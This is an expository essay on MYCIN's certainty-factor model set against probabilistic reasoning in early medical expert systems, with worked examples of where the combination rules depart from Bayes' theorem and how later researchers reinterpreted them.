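# Certainty factors versus probability: whether rule-based expert systems could trade coherence for efficiency, and what it cost in diagnostic accuracy

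## Why did the builders of early expert systems set probability aside?

A rule-based expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by chaining if-then rules its builders obtained from a human expert. These programs were among the best-known products of artificial intelligence research in the 1970s and 1980s, and many dealt with medicine. Medical rules are rarely certain. A doctor who looks at a stained sample under the microscope can conclude only that one family of bacteria is likely, so a program that imitates the doctor needs degrees of belief and a way to combine them when several rules bear on the same question. The set of formulas a system uses for this is its calculus.

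Medical programs had used probability theory to reason under uncertainty since the 1960s, but MYCIN, the most influential expert system of the period, did not. Its builders at Stanford University devised certainty factors (CFs), numbers from -1 to 1 that represent how much evidence raises or lowers belief in a hypothesis, and combined them with simple formulas that break the laws of probability. Defenders of such formulas considered them a sensible compromise because full probabilistic reasoning was too demanding. In 1987 the computer scientist Shimon Schocken argued that rationality cannot be traded for efficiency in this way. Judging between these views requires knowing why MYCIN's builders chose certainty factors, and speed was only a small part of their reasoning.

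### MYCIN and its rules

MYCIN advised physicians on treating bacterial infections, first of the blood and later meningitis. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of their retrospective, the MYCIN team split the physician's problem into four steps: deciding whether the infection matters, which organism causes it, which drugs might work, and which of those suits the patient. Most of the uncertainty enters at the second step. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism from a culture, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to choose a drug based on early clues such as the organism's shape and the patient's history. As evidence that many physicians chose badly, the team cited a 1972 study of a community hospital in which expert reviewers judged 13 percent of antibiotic decisions rational and 66 percent clearly irrational.

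Edward Shortliffe, who wrote MYCIN as a doctoral student, translated several of the program's rules into English in *Details of the Consultation System*. One rule is roughly that if nobody yet knows the organism's identity for certain, and it is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard violet stain), is rod-shaped, and grows in air, then there is strongly suggestive evidence, of strength 0.8 (the certainty factor), that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

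MYCIN worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal and took their conditions as new goals. When the rules could not settle a condition, it prompted the physician for the answer. Because almost no rule was conclusive, MYCIN tried all the relevant ones instead of stopping at the first success, and accumulated the evidence. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

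### What probability asks for

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a finding should change the probability of a disease:

P(D | S) = P(D) × P(S | D) / P(S)

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of disease D after the doctor sees symptom S equals the earlier probability of D, times the probability that a patient with D shows S, divided by the overall probability of S. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, and that fever occurs in 80 percent of the appendicitis cases and 20 percent of the others. Then 16 of the 20 have a fever, and so do 16 of the remaining 80. The probability that a patient with a fever has appendicitis is therefore 16/32, or one half, up from one fifth before the fever was known.

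The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of appendicitis start at 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of fever is its probability if the patient has appendicitis divided by its probability if the patient does not, or 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 1.

A second finding complicates the calculation. Suppose the patient also has a rapid pulse, which occurs in 80 percent of appendicitis cases and 20 percent of the others. If fever and rapid pulse are independent within each group, the likelihood ratios multiply to 16, the odds rise to 4 to 1, and the probability of appendicitis is 80 percent. But if fever causes the rapid pulse, so that every patient has both or neither, the pulse adds nothing and the probability stays at 50 percent. The percentages for each finding are the same in both cases, so choosing between the answers requires knowing how often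 the two findings occur together in patients with the disease and in patients without it.

A table that could answer every such question, called the joint distribution, would list the probability of each combination of values of all the variables. For n yes/no variables there are 2^n combinations, but only 2^n - 1 probabilities have to be found, because they must add up to 1 and the last follows from the rest. Three variables, such as appendicitis, fever and pulse, require 7 numbers, and thirty require 1,073,741,823. Shortliffe counted 65 clinical parameters in the 1975 version of MYCIN, such as the site of a culture or the age of the patient. Even if each had taken only two values, and many took more, the table would have required about 37 quintillion numbers.

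### Simple Bayes on the surgical ward

Medical programs that used probability usually relied on simple Bayes, also called naive Bayes or idiot Bayes, and none used the full joint distribution. Szolovits's 1995 tutorial, *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, gives the two assumptions of simple Bayes: the patient has exactly one disease from a fixed list, and the findings are conditionally independent given the disease. Once the disease is known, for example, learning that the patient has a fever gives no further information about the pulse. With seven diseases and thirty yes/no findings, the full joint distribution has more than 7.5 billion free entries. Simple Bayes needs 216 numbers, six for how common the diseases are and 210 for how often each finding accompanies each disease.

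Szolovits describes how both assumptions can fail. If the patient's true disease is missing from the list, the program will still pick one that is on it. Adding "other" to the list helps little, because nobody can say how common "other" is or what symptoms it produces. Assuming that the patient has only one disease is a minor fault for acute illness, since two unrelated acute diseases seldom strike at once, but a serious one for chronic illness. The independence assumption fails when symptoms depend on each other, and if many groups of them do, someone still has to estimate a vast number of joint probabilities.

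Even so, the method could do very well. The best-known demonstration came in 1972 from Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, whose program diagnosed acute abdominal pain. It applied Bayes' rule to seven diseases, using probabilities from real patients' data, according to a commentary by Hasman, a medical informatics researcher in Maastricht. The Leeds group tested it during 1971 on 304 emergency admissions, using the findings a mid-grade doctor recorded on first seeing each patient. The program's most probable disease matched the final diagnosis, usually made at operation, in 279 cases, or 91.8 percent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 cases, or 79.6 percent, often judging some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program correctly classified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. It wrongly put six patients with harmless pain in the appendicitis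 group, compared with 27 for the senior doctors.

Eight of the program's 25 failures were patients whose condition was not on its list, which is the fault Szolovits describes. The choice of problem did much to keep that number low, since seven categories covered more than 97 percent of the admissions. It also made good data available, because surgeons soon found out what was really wrong. In a later trial in which hospital doctors used the program, their initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6 to 65.3 percent, and the rate of operations that found nothing to treat fell by almost half, though a standard form for recording symptoms may account for part of the improvement.

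So probability had not failed when the MYCIN team turned away from it. Wardle and Wardle (1978) reviewed the field in *Computer Aided Diagnosis* and concluded that Bayesian models were likely to give the best results. In a 1976 analysis of MYCIN, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Barclay Adams listed several medical programs of the early 1970s whose builders had also switched to other statistical methods or to methods that used no probabilities.

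### The MYCIN team's reasons

The team first planned to use probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a plan for weights between 0 and 1, with Bayes' theorem as the model for combining them. The team needed some kind of weight because Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the Stanford physicians who supplied the early rules, would say that an observation "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, had not needed weights because its rules were all-or-nothing.

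One obstacle was missing data. A Bayesian program needs figures for how often each finding accompanies each organism. Hospital laboratories kept some statistics, but of a different kind, such as that 82 percent of the *E. coli* isolated at Stanford were sensitive to the drug gentamicin. A few of MYCIN's certainty factors, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, came from published studies of incidence. Most came from experts' judgment, which combined how probable an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss. For example, the rule that points to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients leaves out other organisms that also infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics.

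The experts disliked giving numbers. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, described the general experience of people who built such systems: an informant would readily state the if-then part of a rule, try to avoid attaching 0.8 or any other figure to it, and, when pressed, give different answers on different days. Certainty factors do not solve this problem, since they are numbers too, but experts also had an objection specific to probabilities. Shortliffe and his supervisor Bruce Buchanan, when they published the CF model in 1975, reported that an expert might accept that certain findings support a diagnosis to degree 0.7 and yet refuse to agree that the same findings support its opposite to degree 0.3, as probability theory requires. This refusal led them to philosophers' work on confirmation, the study of when evidence supports a hypothesis.

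In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman stresses a motive other than efficiency. Researchers of the time associated probability in medicine with simple Bayes, whose assumptions made programs practical to build but were often false. Shortliffe and Buchanan created the certainty-factor model to escape those assumptions. A patient can have several infections at once, and their program, MYCIN, stored infectious-disease diagnoses as a parameter that could take several true values together, which a one-disease model cannot represent. On this account, certainty factors were partly an attempt to be more realistic than the probabilistic programs. Heckerman thinks the attempt failed, because the certainty-factor formulas make their own independence assumptions, which in some circumstances are stronger than those of simple Bayes.

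The MYCIN team also wanted to keep knowledge in separate rules, and developed certainty factors to handle uncertainty in that form. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking a specialist to "tell us all that you know" did not work. Discussing difficult patients one at a time worked much better, and produced single inferences that the team could write down as single rules and the experts could then read and criticise. Nobody had to worry about the order of the rules. William Clancey, a member of the project, described the original aim similarly in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, as a simple, uniform formalism that was easy to modify.

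Keeping the rules separate also let MYCIN show physicians the rules behind a diagnosis. The team had noticed that physicians tended to reject programs that gave conclusions without justifying them, so their requirements for a medical consultation program included explaining its advice and answering simple questions about its reasoning.

Neither of these last two reasons is enough to justify a new calculus, because a probability can also be written as a rule. Shortliffe pointed out that "the probability of h given e is X" reads naturally as "if e, then conclude h with probability X". But a conditional probability gives the right degree of belief for someone who knows only e. Once the rapid pulse is known as well as the fever, that probability no longer applies, and the new one depends on how the two findings are related. A rule that an expert can add without looking at the others needs a formula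 that ignores this relationship, whether its numbers are called probabilities or certainty factors.

### Speed, questions and upkeep

People who later defended certainty factors as "efficient" could have meant that the method saved computing time, required fewer expert judgments, or made a system easier to build and maintain. A method can have one of these advantages without the others, and the evidence for each differs.

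The MYCIN team wrote little about computing time. They wanted a program fast enough to save a physician's time, and they had MYCIN disregard evidence of strength 0.2 or less so that it wouldn't pursue weak leads and ask pointless questions. Around 1977 they changed the combining formula, partly so that MYCIN could store one measure for each hypothesis instead of two. But they wrote MYCIN in LISP, a language with a reputation for being slow, and said that days saved in development mattered more to them than seconds saved at run time. Certainty factors also had no significant speed advantage over simple Bayes, which takes about one multiplication per disease for each finding. The Leeds program, which used simple Bayes, was giving answers on a working ward in 1971. Computing time is a serious objection only to using the full joint distribution or a model nearly as rich.

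The number of judgments experts had to supply mattered more. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote an internal memo that described five alternatives to the CF model and urged serious consideration of one that added prior probabilities, the probabilities of hypotheses before any evidence. The team never implemented it. They were short of time and the program was already performing well, but some of them also preferred one number per rule to a sounder calculus that required experts to estimate two or more. With almost 500 rules, a second number for each would have meant asking hundreds more questions of specialists who already disliked estimating the first.

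Ease of building and maintenance seems to have mattered most. Shortliffe could quickly show Cohen and Axline what their latest rules did, which kept them interested and exposed mistakes early. How much work this saves over the life of a system is less clear. Doyle argued that a number attached to a rule often stands in for exceptions that the expert has not yet spelled out. The number makes the first version of the system smaller, he said, but improving the system means working through those exceptions, so the builders end up doing about the same work. He was recommending a rival method that used no numbers, and he offered no measurements, but his point applies to any saving that comes from leaving the relations between rules unexamined.

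### What the laws of probability protect against

In exchange, the builders gave up coherence, which requires a set of degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. A certainty factor represents a change in belief, so coherence is judged by the beliefs that result from it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether the model was meant to capture how physicians think or how they ought to think. The team answered that it was neither, and that they wanted a program that reached good decisions and that physicians could understand. Whether that answer is adequate depends on why anyone should want coherence, for which philosophers have two standard arguments.

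The older argument for coherence concerns bets. Suppose a doctor believes to degree 0.7 that a patient has appendicitis and to degree 0.5 that the patient does not, and treats these numbers as fair prices. The doctor will then pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient has appendicitis, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient does not. Exactly one ticket pays, so the doctor spends $1.20, receives $1.00, and loses 20 cents whatever is wrong with the patient. Any incoherent set of beliefs exposes its holder to some package of bets that is sure to lose money, and no coherent set does. One objection is that nobody was placing bets against MYCIN. Defenders answer that the loss only illustrates a fault in the beliefs, which imply two different values for the same thing.

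A newer argument for coherence is based on accuracy instead of money. Each belief's score is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower total is better. The doctor's beliefs, 0.7 that the patient has appendicitis and 0.5 that the patient does not, total 0.34 if the patient has it and 0.74 if not. The coherent beliefs 0.6 and 0.4 total 0.32 and 0.72. Every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible case, and no coherent set can be beaten this way. The result holds for a wide family of scoring rules.

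The guarantee is of limited use to someone building a diagnostic program. A better coherent set of beliefs exists, but finding it may take a lot of computation, and here the improvement is only 0.02. The guarantee also doesn't mean that coherent beliefs in general are more accurate than incoherent ones. A doctor who gives appendicitis a probability of 0.01 and its absence 0.99 is coherent, but if the patient turns out to have appendicitis, that doctor scores 1.96, nearly six times as bad as the incoherent colleague's 0.34.

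## How do certainty factors combine evidence, and where do they contradict probability?

To judge whether certainty factors are coherent, we need to know exactly what change in belief each number represents. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined certainty factors in terms of probability in 1975. They could not derive exact formulas for combining certainty factors from these definitions, so they offered approximations. The approximations are inconsistent with the definitions even in very simple cases. Later researchers explained why and found that a different definition removes part of the inconsistency.

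### What the numbers meant in 1975

Shortliffe and Buchanan began with a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD). Let P(h) be the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence e, and P(h | e) its probability afterwards. If the evidence raises the probability, then MD is 0 and

MB = (P(h | e) - P(h)) / (1 - P(h))

If the evidence lowers the probability, then MB is 0 and

MD = (P(h) - P(h | e)) / P(h)

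The certainty factor is MB minus MD. A positive certainty factor is therefore the share of existing doubt that the evidence removes, and the magnitude of a negative one is the share of existing belief removed.

Suppose half of 100 patients have a disease, and a symptom occurs in 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the well. Then 40 sick patients and 10 well ones have the symptom, so a patient who has it is sick with probability 0.8. The symptom reduces the probability that a patient is well from 0.5 to 0.2, a 60 percent reduction, so its certainty factor is 0.6. The absence of the symptom reduces the probability that a patient is sick by the same proportion, so its certainty factor is -0.6.

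On this definition, evidence that supports a hypothesis to degree 0.6 counts against its opposite to degree 0.6. This fits the experts' refusal to treat support of 0.7 for a diagnosis as support of 0.3 for its opposite. In *Different Notions of Uncertainty in Quasi-Probabilistic Models* (1988), van der Gaag relayed the computer scientist Judea Pearl's explanation that people hear "supports" as a claim about a change in belief. If evidence lowers the probability that a patient is healthy from 0.9 to 0.5, no expert would say it supports health, although 0.5 is still a substantial probability. The experts' objection was a reason to distinguish changes in belief from beliefs, but not to give up probability, which can express both.

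Under the 1975 definition, the certainty factor of a symptom depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 percent of patients have the disease, the same symptom raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.31, and the certainty factor is 0.23 instead of 0.6. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges this, noting that the certainty factor is close to P(h | e) when the prior probability is small. It defends ignoring priors on the ground that each of many competing organisms has a small one. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes/no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

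### Two rules for the same conclusion

When two rules with positive certainty factors X and Y supported the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined them by the formula

X + Y - XY

and when both were negative, by X + Y + XY. This is the parallel rule. The idea behind it is that the second piece of evidence removes its share of whatever doubt the first one left. If the patient has two symptoms with a certainty factor of 0.6 each, the first leaves 40 percent of the doubt and the second leaves 40 percent of that, or 16 percent, so the combined certainty factor is 0.84. The doubt started at 0.5 and is now 0.08, which gives a probability of 0.92 that the patient is sick.

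Suppose that the second symptom also occurs in 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the well, and that the two symptoms are independent within each group. The odds of disease start at 1 to 1, and each symptom has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds become 16 to 1. The correct probability is therefore 0.941, and the 1975 definition assigns the pair of symptoms a certainty factor of 0.882. The parallel rule gives a wrong result here even though both of its inputs are correct and the symptoms are independent within each group.

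Barclay Adams explained the discrepancy in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. By Bayes' theorem, the share of doubt that remains after a symptom is observed is the symptom's frequency among well patients divided by its frequency among all patients, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For both symptoms together, the parallel rule multiplies 0.4 by 0.4, which equals 0.04/0.25. The 0.04 is correct because the symptoms are independent among well patients, but the 0.25 would be correct only if they were also independent in the whole population. Since 32 of the 50 sick patients and 2 of the 50 well ones have both symptoms, the true frequency is 0.34. Dividing 0.04 by 0.34 leaves about 12 percent of the doubt, not 16 percent.

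Two symptoms of one disease will usually occur together more often than by chance in a group of patients, because some of them have the disease and others don't. So when the symptoms are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it, and both favour the disease, the parallel rule always underestimates the probability of the disease. The gap in the example is small partly because the disease is common. If the disease affects 10 percent of patients, each symptom has a certainty factor of 0.23, the parallel rule gives 0.41, and the resulting probability is 0.47, compared with the correct value of 0.64.

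Adams also showed that a rule-writer who accepts the independence assumptions cannot choose the numbers freely. If one piece of evidence proves the hypothesis outright, other evidence that is independent of it, both in the whole population and among the sick, can have no diagnostic value. The constraint is severe even for weaker evidence. If the prior probability is 1/11 and one symptom has a certainty factor of 0.7, the certainty factor of a second supporting symptom cannot exceed 0.0375 (Adams printed 0.035) without pushing the final probability above 1. An expert writing rules one at a time would have had no way of noticing this.

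Van der Gaag observed in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* that Adams's derivation needs three independence assumptions to cover both favourable and unfavourable evidence. The pieces of evidence must be independent in the whole population, among patients with the disease, and among patients without it. These assumptions can all hold only if the hypothesis was already certain or ruled out, or if at least one piece of evidence is irrelevant to it. The two symptoms in the example are both relevant, and they are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it, so they cannot be independent in the whole population.

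### Evidence that points both ways

The original MYCIN kept one total for the evidence in favour of a hypothesis, called the measure of belief, and another for the evidence against it, and subtracted the second from the first. The MYCIN team described a hypothesis supported by eight or nine rules with certainty factors between 0.4 and 0.8, which together brought the measure of belief to about 0.999. One opposing rule of strength 0.8 then reduced the certainty factor to 0.199, just under the 0.2 cutoff below which MYCIN disregarded a hypothesis. This effect occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions.

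Around 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the project, replaced the subtraction with

(X + Y) / (1 - min(|X|, |Y|))

for certainty factors of opposite sign. The denominator uses the smaller of the two numbers, ignoring the minus sign. In the team's example the result is now 0.199/0.2, or 0.995.

Van Melle's formula also agrees better with probability. Suppose the patient in the running example has both symptoms but lacks a third that is equally informative and independent of the others within each group. The absence of the third symptom has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so the odds fall from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1. The correct probability is 0.8 and the correct certainty factor is 0.6. Subtraction gives 0.84 - 0.6 = 0.24, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.62. Van Melle's formula gives 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, which is exactly right even though the 0.84 used to calculate it is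 not. The absent symptom cancels one of the present ones, and under the new formula equal and opposite certainty factors cancel each other regardless of what else is in the total.

The 1975 definition has a deeper problem with conflicting evidence that no combining formula can solve. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, imagined a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.4, one piece of evidence with a certainty factor of 0.7 and another with a certainty factor of -0.5. Taking the favourable evidence first raises the probability to 0.82, and the unfavourable evidence then halves it to 0.41. Taking the unfavourable evidence first lowers the probability to 0.2, and the favourable evidence then raises it to 0.76. The order should not affect the result, but it does because the definition measures favourable evidence as a fraction of the distance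 to 1 and unfavourable evidence as a fraction of the distance to 0. A system of separate rules needs each certainty factor to keep the same value regardless of what else is known, which is impossible under this definition.

### Chains of rules

MYCIN often used the conclusion of one rule as a condition of another. It then applied the serial rule, which multiplies the second rule's certainty factor by that of its condition, or by 0 if the condition's certainty factor is negative.

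Suppose the disease in the example has a complication, which occurs in 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the well. Its prior probability is 0.5, and knowing for certain that the patient is sick would raise it to 0.9, so the rule "if disease, then complication" has a certainty factor of 0.8. If the patient has one symptom, the serial rule gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74. Suppose also that the symptom gives no further information about the complication once the doctor knows whether the patient is sick. Then the correct probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is also 0.74.

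This agreement is more general than the early analyses recognised. Adams thought that no natural set of assumptions would justify the serial rule. Van der Gaag proved that it holds when everyone with the complication has the disease and everyone with the disease has the symptom. A weaker condition is enough, namely that the symptom bears on the complication only through the disease. The probability of the complication then changes linearly with the probability of the disease. If a symptom moves the probability of the disease 60 percent of the way from its prior to certainty, it also moves the probability of the complication 60 percent of the way from its prior to its probability among people with the disease. The serial rule is therefore exact for favourable evidence under the 1975 definition.

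The serial rule fails when the evidence is unfavourable. If the symptom is absent, the probability of disease falls to 0.2 and the probability of the complication should fall to 0.26, which corresponds to a certainty factor of -0.48. The serial rule gives 0, so the belief in the complication does not change. A rule-writer can work around this by adding a separate rule for patients without the disease, but the number attached to the original rule does not contain the necessary information. Heckerman concluded that every rule needs a second number for when its condition is false.

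### "And" and "or"

Most of MYCIN's rules had several conditions, such as the stain, shape and growth of an organism. When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN took the smallest certainty factor among those joined by "and", or the largest among those joined by "or". It then multiplied the result by the rule's own certainty factor.

The rules that assign "A and B" the minimum of the two certainty factors and "A or B" the maximum have the weakest connection to probability. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect half of the patients, and a patient has a symptom of each that gives it a certainty factor of 0.6. The probability of having both diseases rises from 0.25 to 0.64, a certainty factor of 0.52, but the minimum is 0.6. The probability of having at least one rises from 0.75 to 0.96, a certainty factor of 0.84, but the maximum is 0.6. Adams gave the most extreme case, in which two hypotheses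 exclude each other. The probability that both are true is zero whatever the evidence, but the minimum of their certainty factors can be well above zero.

Van der Gaag showed that the minimum can give the wrong certainty factor for two hypotheses together, even when one is a special case of the other. Wise and Henrion had suggested that the model assumes this kind of overlap, in which the probability of both hypotheses is the smaller of their two probabilities. But certainty factors measure changes in probability. For example, suppose that the evidence raises the probability of a particular infection from 0.2 to 0.6 and the probability of infection in general from 0.5 to 0.7. The certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.4. "Both" just means the particular infection, so its certainty factor should be 0.5, but the minimum is 0.4. Van der Gaag doubted that any natural assumptions would justify the minimum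 and maximum rules. Adams had thought that these rules mattered little in practice, but van der Gaag disagreed, since MYCIN applied one of them whenever a rule had more than one condition. Simulations later measured how much error the minimum causes.

The rule for "or" also conflicts with the parallel rule. MYCIN's builders encouraged experts to split "if A or B, then D" into "if A, then D" and "if B, then D". The two versions are equivalent when the conclusions are certain, but if each rule has a certainty factor of 0.6 and the patient has both A and B, the single rule gives 0.6 and the split pair gives 0.84. The MYCIN team acknowledged this but did not expect the difference to matter much in practice.

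### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman started with the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted the formulas to have and asked what the numbers would have to mean, rather than starting with the 1975 definition and asking whether the formulas follow from it. The order and grouping of the evidence should not matter, a certainty factor of 0 should change nothing, equal and opposite certainty factors should cancel, and 1 and -1 should stand for proof and disproof. A rule's certainty factor should also stay the same whatever other evidence the program has.

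One definition that meets these requirements uses the likelihood ratio of the evidence, L:

CF = (L - 1)/L if L is at least 1

CF = L - 1 if L is less than 1

For favourable evidence this means that 1 - CF = 1/L. The parallel rule X + Y - XY is another way of writing 1 - (1 - X)(1 - Y). For two pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂, it therefore gives

1 - 1/(L₁L₂)

which is the certainty factor for a likelihood ratio of L₁L₂. So the parallel rule now does the same thing as odds-likelihood updating, the method of multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. In the example, each symptom has a likelihood ratio of 4 and therefore a certainty factor of 0.75. The parallel rule gives 0.75 + 0.75 - 0.5625 = 0.9375, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16 and, with a prior of 0.5, a probability of 0.941. This is the correct answer.

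The 1975 certainty factor for a symptom that favours the disease is 1 minus the ratio of the symptom's frequency among patients without the disease to its frequency among all patients, or 1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The new definition instead divides by the symptom's frequency among patients with the disease, which gives 1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. This value stays the same whether the disease is common or rare.

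Van Melle's formula for opposite signs also becomes exact. With two symptoms present and one absent, it gives (0.9375 - 0.75)/(1 - 0.75) = 0.75, which corresponds to the correct likelihood ratio of 4. The team had adopted the formula to keep one opposing rule from swamping many supporting ones, but it also happens to match Bayes' theorem under this definition, which the original subtraction does not.

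Heckerman showed that infinitely many definitions have the required properties. Another simple one is (L - 1)/(L + 1), which Richard Duda, a designer of the PROSPECTOR expert system, had noticed earlier. It requires a different parallel rule, (X + Y)/(1 + XY). When the prior is 0.5, this definition gives the same numbers as the 1975 one, so the two can be compared directly.

| Definition of CF | CF of one symptom | Parallel rule (both favourable) | CF of both | Probability, prior 0.5 |
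|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 definition | 0.6 | X + Y - XY | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| (L - 1)/L | 0.75 | X + Y - XY | 0.9375 | 0.941 |
| (L - 1)/(L + 1) | 0.6 | (X + Y)/(1 + XY) | 0.882 | 0.941 |

All of these alternatives depend on L alone. Heckerman's follow-up, *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (1986), gives the corresponding general result. If conditionally independent pieces of evidence are to have separate, fixed effects, a probabilistic measure of change must be an increasing or decreasing function of the likelihood ratio. The idea is much older than expert systems. The philosopher Charles Peirce pointed out in 1878 that the logarithms of likelihood ratios add up.

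The MYCIN team worried that the parallel rule approaches 1 very quickly. Ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.3 each, for example, combine to 0.97. Under the likelihood-ratio definition, this means that the odds have risen about 35-fold, not that the hypothesis is nearly certain. A hypothesis that started with a probability of one in a thousand would now have a probability of about 3.4 percent.

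### What the new definition leaves unsolved

The (L - 1)/L definition does not make the rest of the calculus exact. Heckerman later described the serial, minimum and maximum rules as close approximations to probability under this definition, but the accuracy of the serial rule depends on the numbers. In the example of the complication, the serial rule gives 0.67 and the correct value is 0.65. But if the disease affects only 10 percent of patients, and the complication occurs in 90 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the well, the serial rule gives 0.72 and the correct value is 0.48. A symptom with a likelihood ratio of 4 still leaves a rare disease improbable, so it should raise the belief in the complication only modestly. The 1975 definition makes the serial rule exact for favourable evidence and the parallel rule wrong, and the new definition reverses this.

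MYCIN also used certainty factors to decide which hypotheses to pursue, but a hypothesis can have the higher certainty factor and the lower probability. In an example from Adams, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. The 1975 certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks first. The formula (L - 1)/L gives 0.56 and 0.94, which leaves the ranking wrong. No measure of change can rank hypotheses correctly without their starting probabilities. The MYCIN team accepted that this would have been a serious objection if MYCIN had needed a single best diagnosis, but it only needed a group of leading candidates to treat.

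One also cannot simply reinterpret the numbers in an existing program. According to Heckerman, MYCIN's builders asked experts vague questions, such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis, and got rough estimates of P(h | e). He proposed asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis has a prior probability of one half, and then to estimate its probability given the evidence. An answer of 0.8 implies a likelihood ratio of 4, which determines the certainty factor under either definition.

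### Three or more hypotheses

The new definition also has a drawback, since multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Simple Bayes already assumes independence given each disease, but independence given that the patient does *not* have the disease is an additional assumption. It is reasonable if the only possibilities are sick and well. If there are several diseases, "not this disease" is a mixture of all the others, and findings that are independent within each disease will usually be correlated in the mixture.

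Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, gives the example of two thermometers with independent errors measuring the same temperature. If we know the temperature is exactly 38 degrees, one reading gives no information about the other. If we know only that it is not exactly 38 degrees, the two readings are strongly related, because both are close to the same unknown value.

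Johnson proved that if three or more hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and given its negation, then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any one hypothesis. Under these assumptions, a program could never combine two useful findings about the same disease, which is the purpose of the parallel rule.

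The proof is short. For each hypothesis Hᵢ, the two independence assumptions for evidence E₁ and E₂ together imply that

P(E₁)P(E₂) - P(E₁)P(E₂ and Hᵢ) - P(E₁ and Hᵢ)P(E₂) = P(E₁ and E₂)(1 - P(Hᵢ)) - P(E₁ and E₂ and Hᵢ)

Now add up these equations for all n hypotheses. Since exactly one hypothesis is true, the probabilities of E₂ together with each Hᵢ add up to P(E₂), and similarly for the other terms. What remains is

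(n - 2) P(E₁)P(E₂) = (n - 2) P(E₁ and E₂)

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and nothing follows. With three or more, dividing by n - 2 shows that E₁ and E₂ are independent in the whole population. But if two findings are independent in the whole population, among patients with the disease, and among patients without it, at most one of them can be relevant to the disease. Van der Gaag found the same problem in Adams's derivation.

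Johnson settled a dispute that began in 1981, when Pednault, Zucker and Muresan made the stronger claim that under these assumptions no evidence could change any probability. Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, refuted them with a counterexample in which one piece of evidence proves one of three hypotheses and the other is irrelevant to all three. Johnson then constructed a case with four hypotheses in which both pieces of evidence change some probabilities, but one affects only the first two hypotheses and the other only the last two.

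The theorem shows that the assumptions are practically impossible to satisfy, and it applies to MYCIN, which had to choose among many possible organisms. It does not show how large an error results from using the formula anyway. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three equally common diseases, A, B and C, and that each of two symptoms occurs in 80 percent of A cases, 50 percent of B cases and 20 percent of C cases, independently within each disease. If the patient has both symptoms, simple Bayes, the method that certainty factors were meant to improve on, gives the correct probabilities of 0.69, 0.27 and 0.04. Odds-likelihood updating, applied to each disease separately, gives 0.72, 0.33 and 0.05. These add up to 1.10, so they are incoherent, but the errors are modest and the order is right.

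### PROSPECTOR's two numbers per rule

SRI International developed PROSPECTOR in the 1970s to help geologists assess possible ore deposits. The system used likelihood ratios from the start, and Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson published its method in 1976. They assumed that pieces of evidence were independent of each other given a hypothesis, and also given its negation. Johnson thought this assumption was acceptable for a single hypothesis and its negation but a mistake for a longer list of alternatives.

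Each of PROSPECTOR's rules had two likelihood ratios, one for when its condition was true and one for when it was false. The program also needed a prior probability for the condition and another for the conclusion. When the condition was itself uncertain, Duda, Hart and Nilsson started from the weighted average

P(h | e′) = P(h | e) P(e | e′) + P(h | not e) P(not e | e′)

where e′ is the observation that bears on the condition e. As van der Gaag explains, this is valid if e′ says nothing more about h once the truth of e is known. It gives the same straight line that justifies MYCIN's serial rule for favourable evidence, and it continues downwards when the evidence is unfavourable. In the example of the complication, the absence of the symptom lowers the probability of the complication to 0.26, where MYCIN would have left it at 0.5.

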